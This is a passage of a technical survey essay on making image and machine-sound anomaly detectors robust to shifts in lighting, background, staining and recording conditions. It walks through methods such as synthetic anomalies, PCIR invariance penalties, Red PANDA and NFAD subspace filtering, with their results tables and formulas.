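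FiCo takes slightly more computing time than GNL. On the toothbrush images in MVTec AD, it needs 18.1 seconds per training epoch and 46.2 milliseconds per test image, compared with 13.3 seconds and 40.8 milliseconds for GNL. It also isn't very sensitive to its loss weights. Varying any one of them changed the average on MVTec AD by at most 0.6 points, though that is about as large as FiCo's lead over the published GNL.

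RD++ has no mechanism aimed at style, but on PACS it comes within 1.1 points of the rerun of GNL and beats it on sketches, by 60.6% to 58.1%. Unlike GNL, RD++ trains on simulated anomalies as well as normal images.

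## Can artificial anomalies replace the missing labels?

Simulated anomalies, which RD++ already uses in training, could also supply the contrast that one-class training lacks. In the example with bolts and nuts, the detector saw only undamaged bolts under warm light, so it had no reason to prefer shape to hue. Suppose an engineer makes three altered copies of each photograph:

| Photograph | Shape | Hue | Label |
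|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | Normal |
| Recoloured | 0 | 1 | Normal |
| Distorted | 1 | 0 | Anomalous |
| Distorted and recoloured | 1 | 1 | Anomalous |

A least-squares fit now gives shape a weight of 1 and hue a weight of 0, although nobody has collected a defective bolt or installed a second lamp. The copies have to change shape and hue independently. If the two always changed together, only the first and last rows would remain, and the fit could just as well put the weight on hue.

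The engineer supplies the missing information by deciding that a new hue leaves a bolt normal and a new shape doesn't.

### Distorting the content and keeping the style

*A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (Mirzaei, Nafez et al., 2025) automates both kinds of alteration. To find the content of an image without labels, it uses Grad-CAM, which marks the regions that most influence a classifier's output.

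1. A network pretrained on ImageNet processes a normal image and a lightly altered copy, for example one with different colours. Grad-CAM produces a map for each, and multiplying the maps keeps the regions that matter in both.
2. A window covering 20% to 50% of the image slides over the combined map to find the region with the highest total.
3. Two harsh alterations, such as rotation and elastic warping, distort that region. The rest of the image stays as it was, so the artificial anomaly keeps most of the original's style.
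4. Light alterations, such as colour jitter, blur and horizontal flips, then produce two views of the normal image and two of the artificial anomaly, without changing their labels.

Grad-CAM highlights the image regions that most influence a network trained to classify everyday objects, and these may not be the regions that matter to an inspector. Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less suited to textures such as leather, which have no central region.

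The detector consists of a teacher and a student, both ResNet-18 networks. The teacher is pretrained and frozen, except for a new final layer that learns to separate normal images from artificial anomalies. The student is trained from scratch. Each network's output $f$ combines averaged features from three of its blocks with the output of its final layer.

Write $s(u,v)=\exp(\cos(f_S(u),f_T(v))/\gamma)$ for the similarity between the student's output on image $u$ and the teacher's on image $v$, where the constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly small differences count. Let $x^1,x^2$ be the views of a normal image, $a^1,a^2$ their artificial anomalies, and $V$ all the views in the training batch. The student's loss for that image is

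$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{2}\log\frac{s(x^i,x^1)+s(x^i,x^2)}{\sum_{v\in V}\left[s(x^i,v)+s(a^i,v)\right]},$$

plus the same expression with student and teacher swapped. The numerator rewards the student for matching the teacher on either view of the same normal image. The denominator penalises it for matching the teacher on artificial anomalies. Since the anomaly score is the discrepancy between the two networks, training directly raises the scores of artificial anomalies.

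This also addresses GNL's problem, where a new lamp changes the teacher's features but not the student's. Here the student learns to match the teacher on recoloured normal images, so the discrepancy between them should stay small for style changes that resemble the light alterations.

### Results on altered backgrounds

Mirzaei and colleagues tested the method on twelve pairs of standard and shifted test sets, mostly of medical images, street scenes and industrial products. They made their own shifted sets for MVTec AD and VisA, an inspection dataset with 12 product types. They used the Segment Anything Model to outline each product, then recoloured the background. The texture images in MVTec AD have no background, so they added a border instead. In Waterbirds, land birds are normal and water birds are anomalous, and the background changes from land to water.

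All values are AUROC in per cent. DRAEM learns from normal images with foreign textures blended in, and UniAD uses one model to reconstruct features for many products.

| Detector | MVTec AD | Shifted | VisA | Shifted | Waterbirds | Shifted | Average of 12 | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD4AD | 98.5 | 56.8 | 96.0 | 64.7 | 55.9 | 53.6 | 78.3 | 57.6 |
| GNL | 96.5 | 54.0 | 89.3 | 60.2 | 57.1 | 53.9 | 77.9 | 58.2 |
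| DRAEM | 98.1 | 62.7 | 96.3 | 58.0 | 53.1 | 52.5 | 79.3 | 61.4 |
| UniAD | 86.6 | 72.8 | 84.0 | 70.1 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 63.9 |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | 94.2 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 82.1 | 76.5 | 74.0 | 88.3 | 76.6 |

The new method beats the next best detector by an average of 12.7 points on the shifted sets. It loses some accuracy on unshifted industrial images, and it isn't the best detector on Waterbirds. DRAEM also trains on artificial anomalies, yet its score drops 35 points on MVTec AD, so training on such anomalies isn't enough.

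Recoloured backgrounds resemble colour jitter, which raises the same suspicion as GNL's training with AutoContrast. But a version with the light alterations and no artificial anomalies scored only 54.3% on shifted MVTec AD, and it averaged 59.8% over five of the shifted sets. Adding the artificial anomalies and the teacher's classification task, with an ordinary student loss, raised the average to 70.2%, and the full method reached 79.7%. Distorting a random region instead of the one Grad-CAM selects gave 73.0%.

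How the anomalies are made matters a good deal too. Over seven shifted sets the full method averaged 79.9%. With anomalies from Dream-OOD, which generates new pictures using a text-to-image model, the figure was 66.0%, perhaps because generated pictures have a style of their own. CutPaste, which moves a patch within the same image, gave 69.1%. Distorting the whole image did less harm. It averaged 73.0% over ten sets, compared with 76.8% for the full method. (The paper prints 65.9% for whole-image distortion, which doesn't match the ten results beside it.)

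It is unclear whether the training data for these results included images from the shifted conditions. The main text says it included none, but an appendix says that shifted normal images were added to every collection and made up 5% of the training data. If the appendix is right, the detector had an advantage. A separate experiment that did include 5% gives slightly different figures for MVTec AD, 95.5% and 86.1%, which suggests that the main results for MVTec AD did not use any. GNL scored only 52.7% on the shifted images in that experiment, so training on a few such images doesn't make the task easy.

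### A harmless change in one product is a defect in another

The method treats colour jitter and horizontal flips as harmless for every product, but *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists "color" and "flip" among the real defects of metal nuts in MVTec AD. A detector trained to accept recoloured nuts may well accept discoloured ones, and a mirrored photograph of a good nut may look much like a nut lying the wrong way up. Conversely, the method treats rotation as a harsh alteration, but a round bottle photographed from above looks the same when rotated. *Attention Map-guided Two-stage Anomaly Detection using Hard Augmentation* (2021) found that some classes still resemble normal data after rotation, so normal-looking images are labelled as anomalies during training.

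I think of this as the main objection to artificial anomalies: they encode a guess about real ones.

 

Mirzaei and colleagues prove a bound that makes the dependence on this guess explicit. Let $p_{\text{art}}$ and $p_{\text{real}}$ be the distributions of content in artificial and real anomalies. The gap between a detector's measured loss on artificial anomalies and its true loss on real ones is at most the usual error from finite training data plus a term proportional to

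$$\sqrt{\int \left(p_{\text{art}}(x_C)-p_{\text{real}}(x_C)\right)^2 dx_C},$$

where $x_C$ is the content of an image. The bound assumes that style no longer affects the label. Nobody can calculate the extra term without real anomalies, so it offers no assurance for a particular factory. The researchers expect it to be small when real anomalies are slight alterations of normal items.

For some products, generated defects clearly differ substantially from real ones. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, generated metal-nut defects formed their own cluster, while most real defects fell among the normal nuts, and AUROC was only 66%. Adding one real example of each defect type raised it to 84%. Generated and real hazelnut defects overlapped well from the start. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) proposes using unlabelled data that contain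 some anomalies to choose the settings for the alterations, which helps only where such data exist.

### Missing and misplaced parts under changed light and camera position

A written description of the product can make the guess better informed. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) takes this approach to logical anomalies, which are missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. It uses MVTec LOCO, a benchmark with five products. One is a box of 15 compartments that should each hold one yellow pushpin.

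A person describes the normal product, and the language model GPT-5 proposes 20 ways the product could violate that description. It writes an image-editing instruction for each, such as adding a second pushpin to one compartment. An image editor applies one instruction to each normal image, and people check the results with the help of another model. For the pushpins, 273 of 372 edited training images made it into the training set. A classifier then learns to distinguish the normal images from the anomaly types.

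Some products need several normal classes. Juice bottles contain cherry, orange or banana juice, with a matching picture on the label. With a single normal class, the classifier could accept a bottle whose picture shows the wrong fruit. An automatic clustering step separates these variants, and without it AUROC on unaltered juice bottles drops from 97.0% to 92.2%.

The test protocol has seven conditions: no change, brightness reduced by 20%, 40% or 60%, and image size reduced by 5%, 10% or 15%, with repeated edge pixels filling the border. Each test image gets one condition at random. A single AUROC is computed over the whole mixture and averaged over 100 random assignments. Cao and colleagues' task requires this pooled measure.

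CSAD and SALAD are two of the strongest detectors on the unaltered benchmark. CSAD compares the parts in an image with those in normal images, and SALAD combines scores for appearance and composition. In the table, "separate" is the average AUROC over the six altered conditions, each scored alone, and "mixed" is the pooled AUROC. All values are percentages.

| Detector | Unaltered | Separate | Mixed |
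|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 75.0 | 68.1 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 85.6 | 62.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2 | 77.5 | 73.9 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 68.3 | 65.7 |
| Efe and Temizel, all augmentations | 94.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Efe and Temizel, no brightness or zoom changes in training | 93.2 | 92.8 | 92.5 |

Most of CSAD's loss, 22.7 of 29.6 points, appears within single conditions, and shrinking the picture by 5% lowers its AUROC to 74.7%. SALAD ranks images much better than CSAD within each condition, but its scores shift from one condition to another. On average, only one in seven image pairs in the mixed test shares a condition, and the figures imply that SALAD ranks the other pairs correctly only about 58% of the time. A separate threshold for each condition could repair much of SALAD's loss but little of CSAD's. SALAD also had an advantage, because the test reused its composition maps from the unaltered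 images.

The new classifier loses less than a point, even when it wasn't trained on brightness or zoom changes. On unaltered images it scores lower than CSAD and SALAD, so a factory with tightly controlled lighting and cameras may do better with one of those.

### Why does the classifier's score stay steady?

CSAD and SALAD also train on artificial anomalies, but their scores still depend partly on distance from normal data. Efe and Temizel's classifier instead weighs the normal classes against the anomaly types. Let $N$ be the sum of the exponentiated outputs for the normal classes and $A$ the sum for the anomaly types. The score is the probability outside the normal classes:

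$$s(x)=1-\frac{N}{N+A}=\frac{A}{N+A}.$$

If $N=9$ and $A=1$, the score is 0.1. It stays 0.1 if a dimmer lamp halves both values, to 4.5 and 0.5. A score based only on distance from normal data has no second quantity to cancel the change.

Efe and Temizel offer this only as a possible explanation, and dimming may not affect both sums equally. They also mention the remaining training augmentations, such as blur and noise, which include multiplying individual pixels by random factors between 0.7 and 1.3. That resembles a change in brightness. The classifier's pretrained network may matter too, since it is newer and larger than PatchCore's. Using the same network to score images by their distance from normal features, or training the classifier without blur and noise, would help separate these explanations, but Efe and Temizel report neither test. They also don't compare the language model's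 anomalies with simpler ones, such as pasted patches.

The two perturbations are also simple. Multiplying every pixel by 0.4 does not reproduce the sensor noise and uneven shadows of real low light.

### Anomalies unlike those in training

Efe and Temizel did not measure performance separately on real anomalies outside their generated list. Mirzaei and colleagues tested two very different kinds of anomaly, random noise and photographs of house numbers, and AUROC was at least 95.6% for each of nine collections of normal images. This test is fairly easy because the anomalies differ from normal images, such as brain scans or metal nuts, in style as well as content.

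*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) provides the most direct evidence, using real labelled anomalies. The researchers compared Deep SVDD with Deep SAD, a version that also learns from anomalies, and measured the share of anomalies each caught at a fixed false-positive rate. They trained Deep SAD on one type of anomaly and tested both models on that type and others. On recordings of radio signals, adding one type of misuse to the training data raised the share caught from almost zero to over 93% for that type and a similar one, but lowered it by over 50% for two dissimilar types.

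The harm occurred mainly when the training anomalies resembled normal data. When tops were the normal class, training on shirts improved detection of pullovers but worsened it for some dissimilar items. Training on sneakers improved detection of sandals, boots and bags, and left the other classes about the same. This raises a concern about Mirzaei and colleagues' approach, which keeps artificial anomalies close to normal images so that they can't be identified by style. However, their anomalies are more varied than a single class of clothing, and Ye and colleagues did not test changes in recording conditions.

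Using several kinds of artificial anomaly seems to help but doesn't remove the problem. In *Anomalies, Representations, and Self-Supervision* (2023), a study of particle collisions, one kind lowered detection below the baseline for two of four signals when used alone, but did little or no harm when combined with others. When Ye and colleagues trained on shirts and sneakers together, detection improved for most other classes but still got worse for trousers, which resembled neither. One could easily run a similar test on the pushpins by leaving every instruction that empties a compartment out of training, then testing the classifier on real boxes with a pin missing.

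## What is gained by knowing the environments or the nuisance factors?

An engineer who recolours photographs of bolts has to guess how the lighting will change. With photographs of good bolts under two real lamps, the engineer can measure part of that change instead. If the bolts are alike, any consistent difference between the two sets comes from the lamps. But the engineer has to label every training image with its environment or with the value of a nuisance factor, such as the camera angle.

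### Invariance under intervention

Suppose hospital B stains its tissue slides darker than hospital A and also treats more cancer patients. A comparison of their archives mixes up the two differences, while sending the same samples to both laboratories would isolate the staining. Carvalho and colleagues base their definition of invariance on this second kind of comparison, which causal notation writes as an intervention, $do(E=e)$: set the environment $E$ to $e$ and change nothing else. Let $Z=f(X)$ be the features that an encoder $f$ extracts from an image $X$. They are invariant under domain shifts if

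$$p^{do(E=e)}(Z)=p^{do(E=e')}(Z)\quad\text{for all environments } e,e'.$$

A parallel definition, for covariate shifts, intervenes on the style directly, for example by changing an image's hue.

An encoder that gives every image the same features is perfectly invariant and detects nothing, so the features must also be informative. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this with items made of three numbers. An item is normal if the first two numbers are equal and lie between 0 and 1. The third number is the environment, which is 0 throughout training. At test time, two items arrive from environment 1:

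| What the encoder keeps | Normal item (1, 1, 1) | Anomaly (1, 2, 1) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 1 | Cannot tell them apart |
| First and second | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | Accepts the normal item, flags the anomaly |
| All three | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | Both differ from all the training data |

They measure informativeness by the mutual information between images and features,

$$I(X;Z)=\iint p(x,z)\,\log\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}\,dx\,dz,$$

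though their printed formula omits the logarithm. They add no new loss for it, since most detectors already train with a reconstruction or contrastive loss that favours informative features.

Their own example shows why this may not be enough. Among normal items, the second number always equals the first, so an encoder trained only on these items can discard the second number without increasing the loss. In practice, pretrained networks help because they respond to many features that never vary among the normal images.

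### From independence to a penalty

Nobody can send every sample to every laboratory, so Carvalho and colleagues look for a consequence of invariance that ordinary data can test. Let $W$ be 0 for normal items and 1 for anomalies. Their theorem has two cases. If $W$ and $E$ share a hidden common cause, invariant features must satisfy

$$Z\perp E\mid W,$$

which means that among normal items, and separately among anomalies, the features are statistically independent of the environment. If there is no common cause, the features must satisfy $Z\perp E$, independence over all items together.

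Suppose 10% of hospital A's slides contain a tumour and 40% of hospital B's do, because B's region has an older population. A feature that equals 1 for a tumour and 0 otherwise is invariant to staining, but its average is 0.1 at A and 0.4 at B. Requiring features to be independent of the hospital over all slides would penalise this feature, the most useful one available. The penalty disappears if independence is required only among healthy slides, because the feature is 0 for all of them at both hospitals.

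Carvalho and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty, which they call partial conditional invariant regularisation (PCIR) and add to a detector's usual loss:

$$\Omega_{\text{PCIR}}=\sum_{e\neq e'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(p(Z\mid W=0,E=e),\;p(Z\mid W=0,E=e')\big).$$

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two collections of features are. It compares the typical similarity of two items from the same collection with that of two items from different collections. With a similarity function $k$, its square is

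$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(a,a')+\mathbb{E}\,k(b,b')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b),$$

where $a,a'$ come from one collection and $b,b'$ from the other. Suppose one lamp gives two bolts the feature values −1 and 1, and another gives both bolts 0. The averages are equal, so a comparison of averages finds no difference. With $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, the three terms give 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.354, so MMD does register the difference in spread. With such a function, it is zero only when the two distributions match completely. Carvalho and colleagues preferred it to the Wasserstein distance, which is harder to compute, and to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can be unstable on image data.

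The penalty is "partial" because the training set has no anomalies, so nothing can enforce the condition for $W=1$. In the three-number example, an encoder could output $x_1$ and $(x_1-x_2)(1+x_3)$. Every normal item then becomes $(x_1, 0)$ in every environment, so the penalty is zero. But in environment −1 the second output is also 0 for anomalies, which makes them indistinguishable from normal items. Adding normal items from environment −1 to the training data would not reveal the problem.

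Carvalho and colleagues conjecture that normal data are enough when being anomalous does not affect the style. Digits on coloured backgrounds meet this condition because the background does not depend on which digit is the anomaly. A tumour that changed how tissue takes up stain would not meet it.

### Six detectors on tissue, birds and clothing

They added the penalty to six detectors, including RD4AD, and ran each five times. STFPM is a teacher-student detector whose two networks have the same layout, and CFA adapts pretrained features and compares them with a memory bank. MeanShifted and CSI use contrastive learning, which pulls versions of one image together and pushes different images apart. The sixth, from *Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022), already uses nuisance labels.

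The tissue images are small patches of lymph-node slides from Camelyon17. Training used about 100,000 healthy patches from two hospitals or 151,000 from three, and the table averages AUROC over the hospitals left out of training. In the Waterbirds test, water birds are normal and land birds are anomalous. Only 184 training pictures have water in the background, compared with 3,498 that have land. All the shifted test pictures have water in the background.

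| Detector | Tissue, 2 training hospitals | With PCIR | Tissue, 3 training hospitals | With PCIR | Waterbirds | With PCIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 77.1 | 79.5 | 75.3 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 69.8 |
| RD4AD | 74.5 | 77.3 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 61.7 | 72.3 |
| CFA | 53.7 | 55.5 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 70.5 | 75.9 |
| MeanShifted | 71.2 | 77.3 | 71.5 | 73.9 | 62.9 | 72.6 |
| CSI | 53.5 | 60.1 | 55.6 | 61.8 | 62.6 | 67.4 |
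| Red PANDA | 65.4 | 73.8 | 69.6 | 76.1 | 69.1 | 72.1 |

Every average rises. The paper's text reports gains of 2% to 8% on tissue, which matches the results with two training hospitals. With three, the gains range from almost nothing to 6.5 points, and RD4AD's gain of 0.6 points is well within the variation between runs. For Waterbirds, the text reports gains of 5% to 15%, but the table shows 3.0 to 10.6 points.

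The tissue results also allow a rough comparison between using environment labels and collecting data from another hospital. If the hospitals are numbered consistently across the tables, the same two are left out of training in both set-ups. On those two, the six detectors average 64.2% with two training hospitals and no penalty. Adding a third training hospital raises this to 67.2%, adding the penalty instead raises it to 69.1%, and adding both raises it to 70.1%. The penalty's gain is smaller with three training hospitals for all six detectors, perhaps because a detector trained on more varied slides already learns to ignore some of the staining.

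On Waterbirds, accuracy under the original conditions also rises for all six detectors, by 1.0 to 6.1 points, though this benefit isn't universal. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that invariant features are less sensitive to noise even without a shift.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the penalty lowers accuracy on unshifted images by one to two points for three of the five detectors tested. The detectors were trained on two environments that differed in every factor, then tested on images with cumulative changes to hue, texture, lightness and position. Changing only the hue lowers STFPM's accuracy from 75.2% to 53.0% without the penalty, and from 73.3% to 60.1% with it. When all four factors change, the penalty adds between 2.1 and 6.0 points, and the best detector, MeanShifted, reaches 70.3%.

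The paper also reports the same test on MNIST digits, but the detailed results for the digits are identical to those in the Camelyon17 table for two hospitals. They include results for CFA, which the paper says elsewhere did not work on the digits. The clothing results are therefore more reliable evidence on altered factors.

Too strong a penalty destroys the features. Carvalho and colleagues plotted MeanShifted's features for the digits 4 and 9 on three background colours. At a penalty weight of 0, the colours form separate groups. At 5, the colours overlap while the digits stay apart, and at 150 the digits merge too. In their tests, AUROC rises with the weight and then falls. The best weight on tissue ranged from 1 for CSI to 100 for STFPM and CFA, and the paper doesn't make clear which images were used to choose it. A hospital with no labelled tumours would have no direct way to find the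 best weight.

### Removing a named factor

Cohen and colleagues assume the operator knows one attribute that should not affect whether a sample is anomalous. In their example, every taxi driver in the training videos is a woman and every bus driver is a man. A detector of traffic violations may therefore flag a woman who is driving a bus lawfully. The operator labels each training video with the driver's gender, and the method is designed to remove that attribute from the features.

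Red PANDA fine-tunes a network pretrained on ImageNet in three ways:

1. A contrastive loss pushes apart the features of different images, but only when they share the same nuisance value $n$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{con}=\log\sum_{i,j:\,n_i=n_j}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x_i),f(x_j))}.$$

2. Another loss pulls together two lightly altered versions of the same image.
3. A generator rebuilds each image from its features and its nuisance label.

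When a dataset mixes photographs and sketches of shoes, an ordinary contrastive loss rewards the network for encoding whether an image is a photograph, since that separates it from the sketches. Skipping the mixed pairs, so that photographs are compared only with photographs, removes this reward. The modified loss also spreads each group evenly over the same range of features, so their distributions should match. The generator receives the photo-or-sketch label as an input, so the features have to supply only the remaining information. At test time, an image's anomaly score is the distance to its nearest normal neighbour.

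Matching distributions doesn't guarantee that the right images match. Photographs of boots could be aligned with sketches of sandals even though the photographs and sketches matched in overall distribution. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the correct alignment often appears anyway. PCIR has the same weakness, because MMD also compares whole distributions.

The tests withhold some combinations from training, such as one car model seen from one angle. These combinations count as normal at test time, and three AUROCs measure how the detector scores them. The middle column below should be close to 50%, because a higher value means that the detector tends to flag harmless new combinations as anomalous. The nuisance factor is the camera angle for Cars3D and SmallNORB, two sets of object images. For the shoes, it is whether the image is a photograph or a sketch.

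| Images and detector | Anomalies against all normal items | New combinations against familiar ones | Anomalies against new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D, MeanShifted | 94.3 | 59.5 | 91.7 |
| Cars3D, Red PANDA | 98.5 | 50.6 | 98.0 |
| SmallNORB, MeanShifted | 94.8 | 87.0 | 81.1 |
| SmallNORB, Red PANDA | 95.3 | 58.1 | 94.3 |
| Shoes, MeanShifted | 48.6 | 79.0 | 38.6 |
| Shoes, Red PANDA | 78.1 | 71.1 | 71.9 |

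On SmallNORB, Red PANDA and MeanShifted perform almost equally on the usual measure, but MeanShifted gives most new combinations high anomaly scores. On the shoe data, which is harder, Red PANDA still gives a high anomaly score to a familiar kind of shoe in an unfamiliar format, though it ranks real anomalies higher in 72% of pairs.

Cohen and colleagues also trained a version with one contrastive loss over all images, without grouping them by nuisance value. Its AUROC on anomalies is 78.0% for the cars, 80.5% for SmallNORB and 56.7% for the shoes, between 15 and 21 points below the full method. This comparison is the most direct measurement of what the labels contribute. But every nuisance value in these tests also occurs in training, and only the combinations are new. The tests therefore don't cover unseen values, such as a new lamp over a bracket. On tissue from unseen hospitals, Red PANDA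 without PCIR scores lower than plain RD4AD in both set-ups.

### Environment labels in pretraining

Invariant risk minimisation can't help a detector that has only one normal class, so *Env-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) splits the normal data into two classes. It uses iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which each camera has its own background, vegetation and light. A network first learns to tell two groups of normal species apart, using the camera labels to discourage reliance on the background. The paper then applies eight simple anomaly detectors to the network's features. The test photographs all come from new cameras, and species outside the two groups are the anomalies.

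| Pretraining on iWildCam | Species labels | Camera labels | Average AUROC of eight detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | Yes | No | 63.0 |
| Fish | Yes | Yes | 65.1 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | Yes | 66.8 |
| LISA | Yes | Yes | 71.1 |
| MoCo v3 | No | No | 70.4 |
| EA-MoCo | No | Yes | 71.7 |

Fish favours training steps that help in several environments, and LISA blends selected training images. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method. EA-MoCo, the researchers' own addition, pairs each photograph with the most similar one from another camera and trains the network to produce similar features for both.

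Camera labels account for 1.3 of the 8.7 points by which EA-MoCo beats ordinary classification, the lead that Smeu and colleagues emphasise. Plain MoCo v3 provides the other 7.4 without any camera labels. EA-MoCo beats MoCo v3 with six of the eight detectors but scores 7.4 points lower with one of the others. EA-MoCo pairs each photograph with the most similar one from another camera, which may limit its benefit because that photograph could show a different animal in the same light.

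When Carvalho and colleagues applied this kind of pretraining to their stronger detectors, the detectors performed much worse on altered digits and clothing than the unmodified versions. One possible reason is that a network trained to separate two normal classes discards details that a stronger detector would use.

### Machine sounds with partial labels

DCASE, an annual challenge in sound recognition, provides a test with far more competitors. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) describes its task on faulty machines. For each machine, participants get 990 recordings of normal sound from a source domain and only ten from a target domain, where the speed, load or background noise may differ. All the training recordings have domain labels, and some also have attributes, such as a fan's speed setting or the model of a toy car. The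 200 test recordings per machine have no domain labels or attributes.

DCASE's *Noise-aware Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection for Machine Condition Monitoring* (2026) requires systems to work with and without attributes. The AUROC for each domain compares that domain's normal recordings with anomalies from both domains, so it also penalises a detector whose scores drift between domains.

The organisers' baseline is an autoencoder with two ways to score a recording. The plain version averages the squared reconstruction error. The other uses the domain labels to estimate how errors normally vary in each domain. It measures a test recording against both patterns with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts an error for less where errors usually vary more, and keeps the smaller result:

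$$\min\{D_{\text{source}},\,D_{\text{target}}\}.$$

A recording therefore passes if it looks normal for either domain, and the detector doesn't need to know which one it came from.

On one of the two toy-car sets, target AUROC rises from 37.9% to 53.2%. Averaged over the seven development machines, it rises from 52.7% to 55.1%, while source AUROC barely changes. Scores fall slightly for fans and by 12 points for valves. The comparison changes both the distance measure and the use of labels, so not all of the difference comes from the labels.

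The official score combines AUROC with a version restricted to false-positive rates up to 10%, and takes the harmonic mean over all machines, which gives extra weight to the worst results. In the DCASE (2026) ranking, Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL) came first with 70.24. The next two teams scored 65.46 and 65.45, and the baseline scored 59.80. MERL trained with attributes where it had them and with automatically generated labels, but it also used a second microphone to separate out background noise, so its lead doesn't show how much the labels helped.

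Comparing results for individual machines gives a better hint of whether attributes help. Of the five machines in the final test, the toy drone, sander and blower came with attributes, while the toothbrush and sewing machine did not. The table shows how many percentage points each leading team's AUROC was above the baseline's.

| Team, by its code in the ranking | Average lead, machines with attributes | Average lead, machines without |
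|---|---|---|
| MERL | 14.2 | 7.6 |
| CUMT | 10.4 | 4.3 |
| WHU | 8.6 | 2.6 |

All three teams gained about six points more where attributes were available. Five machines is a small sample, and these may differ in other ways, such as how badly the baseline handles them. Still, the pattern is consistent with the attributes being useful.

### What the labels cost

The labels can be easy to obtain. Factory staff usually know which camera took a picture, and Cohen and colleagues found that CLIP, a general image-and-text model, distinguished photographs of shoes from sketches with 99.97% accuracy. Labels for gradual changes, such as an ageing lamp or a worn microphone, are harder to define. Carvalho and colleagues report that their penalty works less well when environments are not clearly separate. They point to a method that estimates the environments during training, but it needs enough additional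 information about the data.

Normal data from several environments are usually harder to obtain than the labels, and the environments have to contain similar items. Suppose one factory makes mostly steel brackets and another mostly brass ones. The metal is content, but its frequency differs between the factories, so a penalty that matches their feature distributions pushes the detector towards ignoring the metal. The detector could then miss a bracket made of the wrong one. Cohen and colleagues expect Red PANDA to deteriorate in such cases. Healthy patients also differ between hospitals, for example in age, and neither method can distinguish such a difference from one in staining.

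Even with suitable data, a detector that removes a factor can't detect faults that show up only in that factor. Cohen and colleagues assume that the nuisance attribute never affects whether an item is anomalous. That is reasonable for the identity of a camera but riskier for the speed of a motor. A failing motor may run slow, and a detector whose features ignore speed would mistake it for a healthy motor on a lower setting.

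The DCASE baseline keeps some of this information because it compares each recording with the known domains instead of erasing the difference between them. A motor that runs slower than in either domain can still get a high anomaly score. A motor that has dropped from the source speed to the target speed would go undetected, because its sound is normal for the target domain. Detecting the drop requires knowing the intended speed, which the test recordings don't include.

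## Can the effect of a shift be removed at test time without retraining?

Collecting normal data under several sets of conditions takes time, which a factory may not have if it must replace a lamp overnight. An alternative is to keep the trained detector unchanged and correct the features of each test image before scoring them. For example, GNL's feature matching pulls a test image's features towards those of a random normal image. Other methods first estimate how a change in conditions shifts the features, then remove only that shift. When the pose changes, some methods render a normal item from the same angle and compare the test image with it.

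### Filtering out the directions that light and background move

NFAD (nuisance-filtered anomaly detection) begins by training a student network to reproduce a teacher network's features on normal images. The teacher is DINOv3, a pretrained vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates each patch to the others. The student receives only 60% of the patches during training but all of them at test time. The residual $r$ at each patch is then the teacher's feature vector minus the student's.

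The filter needs no anomalies and no images from the new conditions. NFAD builds it from the training images in four steps:

1. Alter the light in each normal image in seven ways, such as brightening it, darkening it, warming its colours or shading it gradually from one side to the other.
2. Separately, replace the background with one of four plain colours or with random noise. The teacher's own features indicate roughly where the object is.
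3. Record how far each alteration moves the teacher's features at every patch, $\Delta z=z(\text{altered})-z(\text{original})$. Both images show the same item, so most of what is specific to that item cancels out.
4. Find the 16 directions that account for most of the movement due to light and the 16 that account for most of the movement due to background. Together they span 32 of the 768 dimensions of the feature space.

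The directions in step 4 are the leading eigenvectors of the average of $\Delta z\,\Delta z^{\top}$. The average of $\Delta z$ itself would be less useful, because brightening and darkening tend to move features in opposite directions and would partly cancel. If the columns of $V$ are the 32 directions, at right angles and of unit length, the filtered residual is

$$r'=r-VV^{\top}r.$$

Suppose there are two features and one nuisance direction, $v=(0.8,\,0.6)$. A new lamp adds (4, 3), which is $5v$, to the residual, and a crack adds (0, 5).

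| Bracket | Residual | Length | Filtered residual | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, old lamp | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Cracked, old lamp | (0, 5) | 5 | (−2.4, 3.2) | 4 |
| Sound, new lamp | (4, 3) | 5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Cracked, new lamp | (4, 8) | 8.9 | (−2.4, 3.2) | 4 |

For the cracked bracket under the new lamp, $v^{\top}r=0.8\times4+0.6\times8=8$, so the filter subtracts $8v=(6.4,\,4.8)$. Before filtering, a sound bracket under the new lamp scores as high as a cracked one under the old lamp. After filtering, one threshold separates cracked brackets from sound ones under both lamps. The filter also shortens the crack's residual by a fifth, because it lies partly along $v$, and would completely remove a stain's residual of $(4,\,3)$, which lies entirely along $v$.

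NFAD computes separate directions for each product and each of four teacher layers. It filters both the teacher's and the student's features, which also filters their difference, and then measures the cosine distance between the filtered features. An image's score is the average of the highest 1% of pixel values in the smoothed anomaly map.

### Nuisance and defects share directions

The stain in the example is not an unusual case. *NFAD* measures the share of a residual's energy, meaning its squared length, that lies in the nuisance subspace:

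$$f=\frac{\|VV^{\top}r\|^2}{\|r\|^2}.$$

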